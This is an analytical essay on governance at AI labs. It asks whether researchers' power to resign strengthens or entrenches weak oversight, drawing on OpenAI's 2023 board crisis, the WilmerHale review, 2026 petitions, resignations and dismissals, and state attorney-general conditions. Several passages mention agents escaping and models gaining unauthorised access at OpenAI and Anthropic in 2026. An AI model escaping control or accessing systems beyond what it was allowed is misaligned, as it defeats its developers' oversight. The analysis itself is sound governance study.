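In April 2025, twelve former employees described OpenAI's structure as part of what it had offered them to join. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had asked the court to accept their amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, in research, policy and technical jobs.

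According to The Decoder's account of the brief, OpenAI had used nonprofit control as a key recruitment tool, especially with people concerned about safety. Some had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed a nonprofit board would keep development ethical. This is a compensating differential, though the brief put no figure on what anyone gave up. For these people, removing the nonprofit's control would be like having their pay cut years after they did the work. Leike, who had not joined the brief, made the same complaint when he called the restructuring "Not what I signed up for".

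One of the twelve, Todor Markov, made a harsher accusation in a sworn statement. The Decoder reports that he called the Charter "a smokescreen" that helped OpenAI recruit and keep idealists but placed no real limit on the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI. He had lost confidence in Altman over the exit agreements of 2024. He also said the filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk personally.

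OpenAI and Altman denied Musk's allegation that they had strayed from the founding mission, as The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reported. Under the company's plan at the time, the nonprofit would have kept shares and paid for charitable projects, while the public benefit corporation took over operational control. This plan addressed the fear that the charity would disappear, but not the concerns of people who had joined because the charity was in charge.

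The judge refused to admit the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she then had to decide. She was ruling on motions to dismiss parts of the case, and at that stage courts consider whether the claims are legally sound and leave disputed facts for later. Her refusal was therefore not a judgment on whether the twelve were telling the truth.

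In May 2025, a few weeks after the filing, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The twelve had already left the company, so they could not have forced this by threatening to leave. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are a much more likely cause, because they had the power to challenge the restructuring. At most, the brief gave them and the public another reason to object.

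Markov's accusation also exposes a weakness in the reversed argument. If researchers stay because they believe a lab has strong oversight, the lab needs to maintain that belief, but it needs real oversight only to the extent that they can tell the difference. A researcher can usually see whether her team gets the computing power it was promised, but she cannot easily find out whether the board would stand up to the chief executive, because that becomes clear only in a crisis. The need to retain staff should therefore do more for safety teams' everyday resources than for boards' powers.

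### Pressure from staff in 2026

By 2026 an OpenAI investor was making the reversed argument, telling Curi that chief executives must "prioritize safety and embrace regulation" to keep top researchers. Regulation usually costs companies money, so an investor has no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for it, and the remark probably reflects a real worry. But it is one anonymous person's opinion about what executives must do, so it cannot show why executives acted as they did.

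A change at a lab supports the argument only if a real risk of staff leaving caused it. Timing alone is poor evidence of that, because other events in the same months gave executives reasons to be more careful even if every researcher had been content. In July OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and about a week later Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by its own models.

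*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees signed in late July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It soon passed 1,000 signatures. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) puts the number from OpenAI at 394. That is less than a quarter of the 1,700 people OpenAI employed in September 2024, and the company has grown a great deal since. In 2023, by contrast, nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

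The petitioners did not threaten to resign. They could hardly have threatened their bosses, since *Pacing the Frontier* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen among its signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the petition, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman had said in an interview that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he was responding to questions raised by the escaped models.

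The petition may have mattered more for what employees learned about one another. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. A researcher who had assumed that few colleagues shared her worries could now see the names of those who did. In Granovetter's terms, people who would act only if enough others did had learned how many might join them, which would make a later threat to resign easier to organise.

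Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He could have made the same point after they vested in November, so giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

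*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. They were applying the competitive-pressure argument to their own careers, and Coxon had stopped accepting that argument.

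Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with much of this but, unlike Coxon, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Such frank agreement from a senior colleague made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent.

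Coxon announced a decision he had already made, so Anthropic had nothing to bargain over, and because he was leaving the industry, his move did not strengthen a rival. Anthropic had reason to change course only if it feared that others would follow him or that the publicity would hurt it. According to Fortune, Anthropic had said shortly before he resigned that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so his departure cannot explain that promise. Later in September, Hubinger quoted approvingly from Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. The resignation may have made such statements more urgent, but Amodei had signed the July petition and had been moving toward this position for months.

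OpenAI's researchers can most plausibly claim to have changed the company's politics. The clearest example is Greg Brockman's cancelled $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group. Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

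An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives the company's positions. People close to the labs gave Curi a less flattering explanation, that executives decided to shape the rules instead of simply resisting them as a political backlash grew and some regulation looked inevitable. Either account would explain the support for the two bills even if nobody feared resignations.

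The cancelled donation is harder to explain in those ways. Brockman gave up a payment to the specific group that staff had objected to, and new evidence about the technology would not have been a reason to cancel it. Staff pressure very probably contributed, but Curi does not report that anyone threatened to resign over the donation, and $25 million was little to a man whose stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Executives may give way on such matters because they want good relations with people who could easily leave, even if nobody mentions leaving.

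Some in Washington think researchers have too much influence. A person close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official praised the company as a partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Both complaints are fairly good evidence of that influence because they come from people who wanted something the researchers opposed.

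Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on accounts given in November by more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

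OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and its spokesperson pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay before the story appeared, so the publicity cannot have caused it. The employees' doubts might have caused it, since they had been raising them internally well before they spoke to a reporter.

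When a manager acts on researchers' safety warnings, it is hard to tell whether she believes the researchers or fears they will leave. A head of research who hears from twenty trusted colleagues that a model is uncontrollable should hold it back even if all twenty have promised to stay. But she also learns from the same conversations that they may leave if she ignores them. Only people who were there could say which reason moved her, and she might not be sure herself. In the public record of 2026, no lab's leaders said that they had strengthened a safety measure to avoid resignations. They would have had little reason to admit it, since executives would rather be seen to act on principle than under pressure.

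### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the day after the New York Times reported that Brockman had dropped the donation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring AI systems by reading the reasoning they produce before answering. Mikita Balesni studied whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and says she coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

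OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear policy violations, but it did not disclose what they were. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

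The researchers gave their account of the dismissals on 8 October, in social media posts and in a letter to three of the bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

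They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues warned that if conduct considered normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The three may have broken written rules that their colleagues routinely ignored, and OpenAI may have begun enforcing those rules after a summer of security failures. A lab needs to control who sees its secrets, and a safety researcher has no special right to read an executive's email. But OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations, and the researchers have an obvious interest in describing their conduct as innocent, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company used the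 rules as a pretext.

The uncertainty may itself have been a deterrent for employees who remained. Those who accepted OpenAI's account learned that it would remove safety researchers for breaking its rules on information, while anyone who believed the three dismissed employees would think twice before speaking candidly to an outside evaluator. Wang urged colleagues to take a stand, and Forlini describes continuing controversy among the staff, but no threat of mass resignation like the one in November 2023 followed. OpenAI had either judged that few people would leave over the dismissals or decided that it could bear the loss.

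### Whose departure would hurt

The investor who spoke to Curi was talking about "top research talent", which mostly means people who make models more capable. If a pretraining leader resigns, the next model may be late or worse. If a safety researcher resigns, the product may not change for months, and the lab may even have one less obstacle to releasing it. A lab that cares mainly about its business therefore has less reason to fear losing safety staff.

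The difference could be large. Suppose a lab has 30 safety researchers and 200 people who build its models, and that losing a safety researcher costs the business $5 million while losing a model builder costs it $50 million.

| Who leaves | Number | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Every safety researcher | 30 | $150 million |
| One model builder in twenty | 10 | $500 million |

If a safety measure would cost the lab $300 million in delayed sales, preventing ten builders from resigning would justify it on business grounds, but preventing the whole safety team from resigning would not. Safety staff therefore have the most influence when they can persuade builders to share their concerns. The July petition and Coxon's resignation threatened the labs more than the small number of people involved suggests, partly because those people included builders. Pachocki and Chen run OpenAI's research,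 and Coxon worked on pretraining.

The figures exclude the effect on the mission, which may suffer more from losing 30 safety researchers than from losing ten builders. A board with a duty to the mission should add that harm to the total, whether or not the company's customers would notice it.

The gap in leverage could also narrow. Competitors pay most for people who can solve the problems holding them back, and in 2026 those were increasingly safety problems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standard, so a researcher who could have fixed its behaviour would have been worth as much as one who made it more capable. Mills reports that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. The people most likely to find them will be hard to replace as long as labs refuse to release models they cannot control, but they will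 lose that advantage immediately if a lab lowers its standard.

Resignations can also weaken the leverage of the staff who remain. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers would leave over safety. If ten of them go to a more careful competitor and the lab replaces them with people who wouldn't leave over safety, only ten remain who could credibly threaten to resign. Hirschman's worry that the most concerned people leave first applies strongly to OpenAI, because Anthropic has been nearby and eager to hire them.

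Many of Anthropic's safety-minded staff consider it the most careful lab, so few have anywhere better to go if they want to keep building leading models. Coxon gave up that work entirely, along with his unvested options. Most people will not do that, so a threat to leave Anthropic over safety is less credible than the same threat at OpenAI, even if more of Anthropic's employees are worried.

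## Does the argument entrench weak oversight?

Staff who press a lab to be more careful rely on the same leverage that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 to reverse Altman's dismissal. Critics of the retention argument think that each such victory over a board weakens oversight for the next time, until it ends in *entrenchment*, a state in which the body formally entitled to remove a leader or policy can no longer do so. Their critique combines four claims:

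1. A board that gives way once teaches everyone that it will give way again.
2. A leader gains by making the lab depend on them.
3. Dissenters leave, so the people who remain favour the leader.
4. Nobody learns whether a predicted collapse was real, because the board gave way.

### The lesson of giving way

Suppose a lab's employees think that half of all boards are firm and give way to one threat in ten, while the other half are soft and give way to nine in ten. They know nothing about their own board, so they expect a threat to work half the time. If the board then gives way once, they should raise their estimate that it is soft to 90% and expect the next threat to work 82% of the time. Directors can make the same calculation, which makes them slower to challenge the chief executive.

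The calculation treats softness as a trait of particular directors, and most of those directors left OpenAI. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* notes that three of the four who voted to remove Altman lost their seats. Staff had little evidence about how firm their replacements would be. But if the old board gave way because of its circumstances, a new board in the same circumstances would be weak too. In 2023 the staff had shares to sell, and Microsoft owned the computing hardware and was offering everybody a job. The shares are now worth far more, though a rival would find it harder to hire the whole workforce at once, because it is much larger.

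No later confrontation has tested the claim. OpenAI's board is not known to have tried to dismiss Altman again, but that could be because the directors thought they would lose or because they were satisfied with him.

### A leader the lab cannot do without

A chief executive who wants to be hard to dismiss can personally handle the most important investors and suppliers and put off preparing a successor. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed a version of this strategy in which managers choose investments that are worth more under their management than under anyone else's.

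In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), the law professors Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel argue that some chief executives have this kind of power, whether or not they sought it, because of a widespread belief that only they can produce superior returns. This differs from the usual explanations for a weak board, which are that the chief executive influences who becomes a director or that scattered shareholders don't bother to vote. Board Agenda quotes their conclusion that "even directors who are faithful agents of shareholders might struggle" to oversee such a person. Adding independent directors would not solve this problem, because an independent director who shares the belief also has good reason to keep the superstar.

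Superstar CEOs need not own much of their companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) cites Elon Musk, with about 12.8% of Tesla, and Jensen Huang, with about 3.5% of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), a Delaware court used the superstar CEO concept in January 2024 when it found that Musk had controlled Tesla's decision about his own pay. The court cancelled the pay award, but Delaware's supreme court restored it in December 2025, ruling that cancellation was the wrong remedy.

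Altman fits the theory quite well, except that OpenAI had no public shareholders, so the belief that protected him was held mainly by employees and Microsoft. There is less evidence that he deliberately made himself indispensable. Toner testified that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). A board in that position depends on the chief executive for its view of the company. But a founder who recruits the staff, raises the money and negotiates with the main supplier becomes hard to replace simply by doing the job well.

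In an early abstract of *Superstar CEOs*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2020) expected a superstar's power to last only as long as markets believe in the person. A run of bad products might end that power, but it would not end Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta. This limit on a superstar's power is reassuring at an ordinary company, where shareholders mostly want to remove a leader who is losing them money. It is less reassuring at a lab with a safety mission, where directors may most need to restrain the chief executive when the products are selling well.

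### Who remains

Several of the people who opposed Altman in 2023, or supplied the evidence against him, had left within a year. Before OpenAI announced the result of its investigation into the dismissal, a commenter on the forum post *An OA update* gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or clearly lose standing by the end of 2024, and a 75% chance that Murati would. Both left. Two correct forecasts are a small sample, but the commenter made them in advance and based them on the view that Altman had won.

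Sherwood News found that few of the people who signed the staff letter had left by September 2024, but the useful comparison would be with the few dozen employees who did not sign. If a third of those non-signers had left by the same date, dissenters were leaving faster, although some non-signers may have missed the letter because they were away.

Later departures are harder to interpret. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July 2026 amid a wider change of leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Heads of safety change jobs for ordinary reasons too, so one such departure is weak evidence of dissent. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn, and Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the company's handling of the matter had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

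Some OpenAI employees still dissent on safety; 394 signed the July petition on slowing AI development. Most of the current staff joined after 2023 and knew who ran the company when they accepted their jobs, so they may be more willing than their predecessors to accept Altman while still objecting to particular decisions. The third claim therefore seems plausible about who would support the board if it tried again to dismiss him, but wrong about whether employees will criticise company policy.

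### The collapse that never came

When a board gives in to executives who predict a collapse, the collapse does not happen, and neither side learns whether it would have happened if the board had refused. People who believed the prediction conclude that the board saved the company, while those who thought it was a bluff conclude that the board gave in for nothing. A board that gives in too readily can therefore go on overestimating the danger for years, whereas one that refused too readily would soon discover its mistake.

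This claim is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that a board should refuse, because refusing would risk the lab just to find out whether it would survive. Directors can instead check how many people have already resigned and whether the others have written offers. They can also look at labs that lost researchers in other circumstances.

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had concluded that they could not supervise him effectively. Because he came back, outsiders can test that conclusion by asking whether the board has been able to supervise him since.

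### Amoral drift

A lab's mission could also weaken gradually under any chief executive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts their theory to AI labs.

In the original theory, the pressure comes from shareholders. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each and it refuses to use a profitable process that pollutes a river. A bidder who would use the process offers $110 a share. A woman with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. She might give up the $1,000 to save the river if the choice were hers alone, but she owns so few shares that her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome. She therefore doesn't feel responsible for the result, and she sells. If most shareholders reason as she does, the bidder wins even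 though most of them would prefer a clean river. Directors who want to keep control may therefore start polluting before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can resist this drift by taking power from shareholders, for example by giving it to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, but it gave no protection against employees and Microsoft, the "superstakeholders" in the Harvard chapter, who could stop the company from working by withdrawing their labour or computers. According to the chapter, the nonprofit structure made matters worse because its directors were so far from daily operations that they misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react.

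The chapter admits that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. Its description of the staff as "irreplaceable" is stronger than the evidence on departures supports. Its forecast of further drift has held up fairly well in some respects. OpenAI has since removed the caps on investors' returns and abandoned its promise to stop competing with any safer project that came close to AGI. But employees with valuable shares, which give them a reason to want profit, have also used their influence for other ends, most clearly when their objections contributed to Brockman's decision to cancel a political donation.

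Toner and McCauley (2024) drew a broader conclusion from their own defeat. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, published in May 2024, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pull of profit and that governments must regulate. A safeguard that works only when the directors are unusually skilled and lucky is not reliable, even if a better prepared board could have done more than their hurried one. The Harvard chapter similarly ends by advising citizens who think AI seriously threatens society not to leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

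### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors Altman had proposed during the crisis, chaired the special committee that hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The law firm criticised the old board for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

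The summary's account of the dismissal is more favorable to the old board than its critics often assume. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust. It found no sign that the board acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. It judged that the board's public statement accurately described the decision and its reasons, and that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

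Very little conduct would oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, so the finding that Altman's removal was not mandatory does not mean it was wrong. The old board's stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid. WilmerHale confirmed that this was the board's reason, but the summary leaves out whether the accusation was true, which readers most needed to know.

The board said in its statement that it had conducted "a deliberative review process", according to Fan and Nguyen's law article on the case, but WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry. Both can be true if the directors deliberated at length about evidence they had not properly checked. This is consistent with Sutskever's testimony about his memo and with his complaint that the process was rushed.

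OpenAI did not publish the underlying report, so outsiders had to take the board's reading of the evidence largely on trust. The board had unanimously endorsed Altman's return and restored his seat as a director. After Toner and McCauley's article appeared, Taylor and Summers defended the board's reading, writing that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their testimony carries some weight because they worked with him. But "any kind of AI safety concern" is broader than the summary's phrase "product safety or security", and Toner had said she was concerned about whether the board could supervise Altman, which bears on safety without being about any product.

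The former directors also objected that nobody had told them in advance about ChatGPT's launch. Their successors replied that it was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Both can be right. Few people expected ChatGPT to succeed as it did, but a board that learns of a public release from social media still has poor sources of information.

Musk's lawsuit did not bring out the review's full findings. His lawyers asked the judge to keep the review from the jury and called OpenAI's intended account of it one-sided, PYMNTS reports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge wanted to avoid a trial within the trial about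 the quality of the investigation. Musk had also asked for Altman's removal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that several witnesses called Altman dishonest. But the jury decided for OpenAI on a threshold issue, so it never reached the allegation that the company had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Neither the review nor the trial has produced a public finding on whether the old board was right about Altman.

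### In defence of staff power

The critique assumes that oversight improves when directors win disagreements with staff. OpenAI's board in 2023 is a poor example of this because it gave almost no explanation for its decision, had not heard Altman's side and was unprepared for the reaction. IMD's commentary described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. Some of the employees who resisted the decision were objecting to bad oversight rather than to oversight itself.

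The board itself was also entrenched. No shareholder could vote the directors out, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would have taken months or years. Only the threat of a walkout could check the board within a week. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas were alarmed that a powerful company was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. But they wanted a form of governance with a better claim to represent humanity, rather than rule by OpenAI's staff, who numbered only 770.

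Staff may also know more than outside directors, because they work with the chief executive daily, while a director may attend a few meetings a year and read what management provides. This is a strong reason to listen to staff about whether a leader is competent or a product is ready. It is a much weaker reason when the leader is accused of misleading the board, because most employees would never have seen what he told the directors. In 2023 the complaints came largely from Sutskever and Murati, who had been close enough to see more than their colleagues.

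The best argument for staff power is that the board might make the next bad decision. For example, directors might dismiss a careful chief executive because she delayed a profitable release. Researchers could save her job by threatening to leave, and the public would probably be grateful. Any measure that would have prevented the staff revolt at OpenAI would also prevent this one.

Whether a staff veto does more good than harm depends on how well employees can tell justified dismissals from mistaken ones. Suppose that boards attempt ten dismissals, of which seven are justified and three are mistakes, and that every wrong outcome is equally harmful. If staff revolts block two of the mistakes and two of the justified dismissals, they do as much good as harm. If employees also defend bad leaders who have made them rich, and so block five of the justified dismissals, the revolts do much more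 harm than good. Knowing the board's reasons would help staff tell the difference, so when a board explains itself, staff are less likely to block a justified dismissal and their veto is more likely to benefit the public.

### Signs of entrenchment since 2023

OpenAI's board has changed a good deal since Altman's return. Some of the main changes were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley leave. Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo |
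| March 2024 | Altman regains his seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart, join |
| July 2026 | David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY join |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, joins the Foundation's board |

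OpenAI's 2024 board appointments brought in experienced executives, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the July 2026 appointments to a possible stock market listing. Neither fact shows that weak oversight is becoming entrenched. Large companies normally want such directors, and people who have run big organisations may be better at dismissing a chief executive than the directors of 2023 were. A clearer warning sign would be if Altman chose the directors, or if those who disagreed with him kept leaving.

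Christiano's appointment is evidence against the idea that only Altman's admirers can join the board. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A leader with complete control over appointments would have little reason to welcome that opinion, unless the company needed to reassure people after a summer of security incidents. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by results it can verify.

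The board is well equipped on paper, but its formal powers are weak evidence that oversight works in practice. In 2024 it set up a committee on mission and strategy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive. The safety committee that Christiano joined can also block a release. However, the 2023 board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and he was reinstated after it did so.

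The Foundation's wealth may now make its directors more cautious about challenging Altman. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that value for the end of 2025 and puts the Foundation's grants for the year at about $41 million. If a dispute with Altman cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth, the charity would lose almost $17 billion on paper, about 400 times what it gave away that year. Even a director with no thought of personal gain could hesitate for that reason. This is Hamdani and Kastiel's problem in a new setting, since the charity now depends on investors' faith in the company and its leader.

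No case of the board overruling management has become public since 2023, though such a case would be the most telling evidence. OpenAI's executives announced the training pauses of 2026 and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and nothing suggests that directors forced either on them. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by mid-September, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). A board that never overrules management may be weak, may agree with management, or may be so strong that managers drop proposals they expect it to reject.

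Private records could distinguish these possibilities. Minutes showing that managers delayed a model because the safety committee was about to refuse it would be strong evidence against entrenchment, while an email showing that directors dropped an inquiry into Altman because they feared another walkout would be strong evidence for it. Outsiders know how the 2023 board reached its decision mainly because a lawsuit made its messages and testimony public two years later, and no comparable record exists for the board that replaced it.

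## Oversight that can withstand departures

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they gave way because they expected a walkout to ruin the company. Labs and legislators could reduce that pressure on other boards by addressing each premise of the retention argument. A lab can depend less on particular people, or accept oversight by outside bodies that its staff cannot threaten. Legislators can write rules that still apply when researchers change employers. A lab can also give employees a say that does not depend on their outside job offers.

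### Surviving a walkout

Preparation weakens the third premise, that the lab could not replace the people it lost. In the earlier model, keeping a distrusted leader was worth 60, a dismissal that staff accepted 100, and a dismissal followed by mass departure only 10. Suppose that a ready successor, good technical records and a secure supply of computing power raise the last figure to 50. The expected value of dismissal becomes:

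100 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p* = 100 − 50*p*

Dismissal is now the better choice whenever *p*, the chance of a mass departure, is below 0.8, compared with about 0.44 before. At a *p* of 0.6, dismissal has an expected value of 70, so the board can go ahead even though a walkout is more likely than not. Less preparation would also have been enough, since at that chance dismissal is better as long as the worst outcome is worth more than about 33. Preparation should also lower *p*, because people who would leave only to escape a collapse have less reason to go.

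The drawback is that preparation also protects bad decisions. Suppose a dismissal would be worth only 80 even if staff accepted it. At a chance of 0.6, its expected value is 38 for the unprepared board, which has no case for it. For the prepared board it is 62, so that board would risk a walkout for a gain of two points.

Succession planning is standard advice for company boards, and the New York Stock Exchange requires most American companies it lists to adopt guidelines that cover succession, including in emergencies. In 2024, OpenAI had people ready to replace its departing research leaders, who ranked below the chief executive. In 2023, by contrast, the board had given Murati one night's notice that she would replace Altman as chief executive. The best internal candidates have usually worked closely with the chief executive, so a director who asks one of them about taking the job may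 alert the chief executive. Such a conversation is less likely to raise suspicion if directors discuss succession with several executives every year.

A lab can also spread technical knowledge so that no training run depends on one person's memory. In their study of industrial disasters, Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations keep traceable processes for safety, and the same records would help a newcomer take over. But more employees then know the lab's methods and can take them to a competitor, so this measure weakens the third premise but may strengthen the second.

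While WilmerHale was still reviewing the dismissal, the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote about how a board prepares and explains such a decision. It advised directors to plan several steps ahead and to consult lawyers, bankers and public relations specialists before acting. OpenAI's board announced the dismissal on a Friday, when news normally gets less attention, but it was a quiet Friday before a holiday week and the story was widely followed. The directors had no clear communication plan, and Altman and his associates took control of the public account of events through social media.

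Foley & Lardner point out that many companies remove executives so quietly that the public never hears of it, so careful preparation can work. However, few of those companies had a rival offering jobs to the whole staff. A board may also be unable to explain itself fully without exposing the colleagues who complained or inviting a lawsuit, but it can decide beforehand what to tell employees in the first hours after the removal. If all it can offer is one vague sentence, it should probably investigate further before acting.

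### Powers held by outsiders

Preparation does not help if directors are unwilling to act. Public officials such as attorneys general can sometimes act in their place, and their offices would not lose staff if a lab's researchers resigned.

In April 2025, the open letter Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Both officials could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public. The letter argued that under OpenAI's plan at the time, only shareholders could have sued over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have had a financial reason to favour profit.

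In October 2025, Delaware and California let OpenAI's revised change of ownership proceed on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California set out its terms in a signed contract, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Both documents give the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint the business's directors, but neither uses that word for its power to remove them.

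The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which can order precautions or halt a release. It must remain a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair cannot sit on the business's board, though he can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI also had to give the committee a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety.

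On safety and security issues, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Foley & Lardner had doubted that the law allowed the old board to put humanity ahead of investors and employees. The condition largely removes that doubt for these issues, but it might not help a board that wanted to repeat the 2023 dismissal of the chief executive. WilmerHale traced that dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to product safety, and a court might not treat a chief executive's honesty as a safety issue.

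A staff revolt would affect some of these powers much more than others:

| Power | What a mass departure could do to it |
|---|---|
| The committee halts a release | Employees who leave cannot release the model, but the committee might lift the halt to win them back |
| The committee orders more tests or safeguards | The lab may have too few people left to carry out the order |
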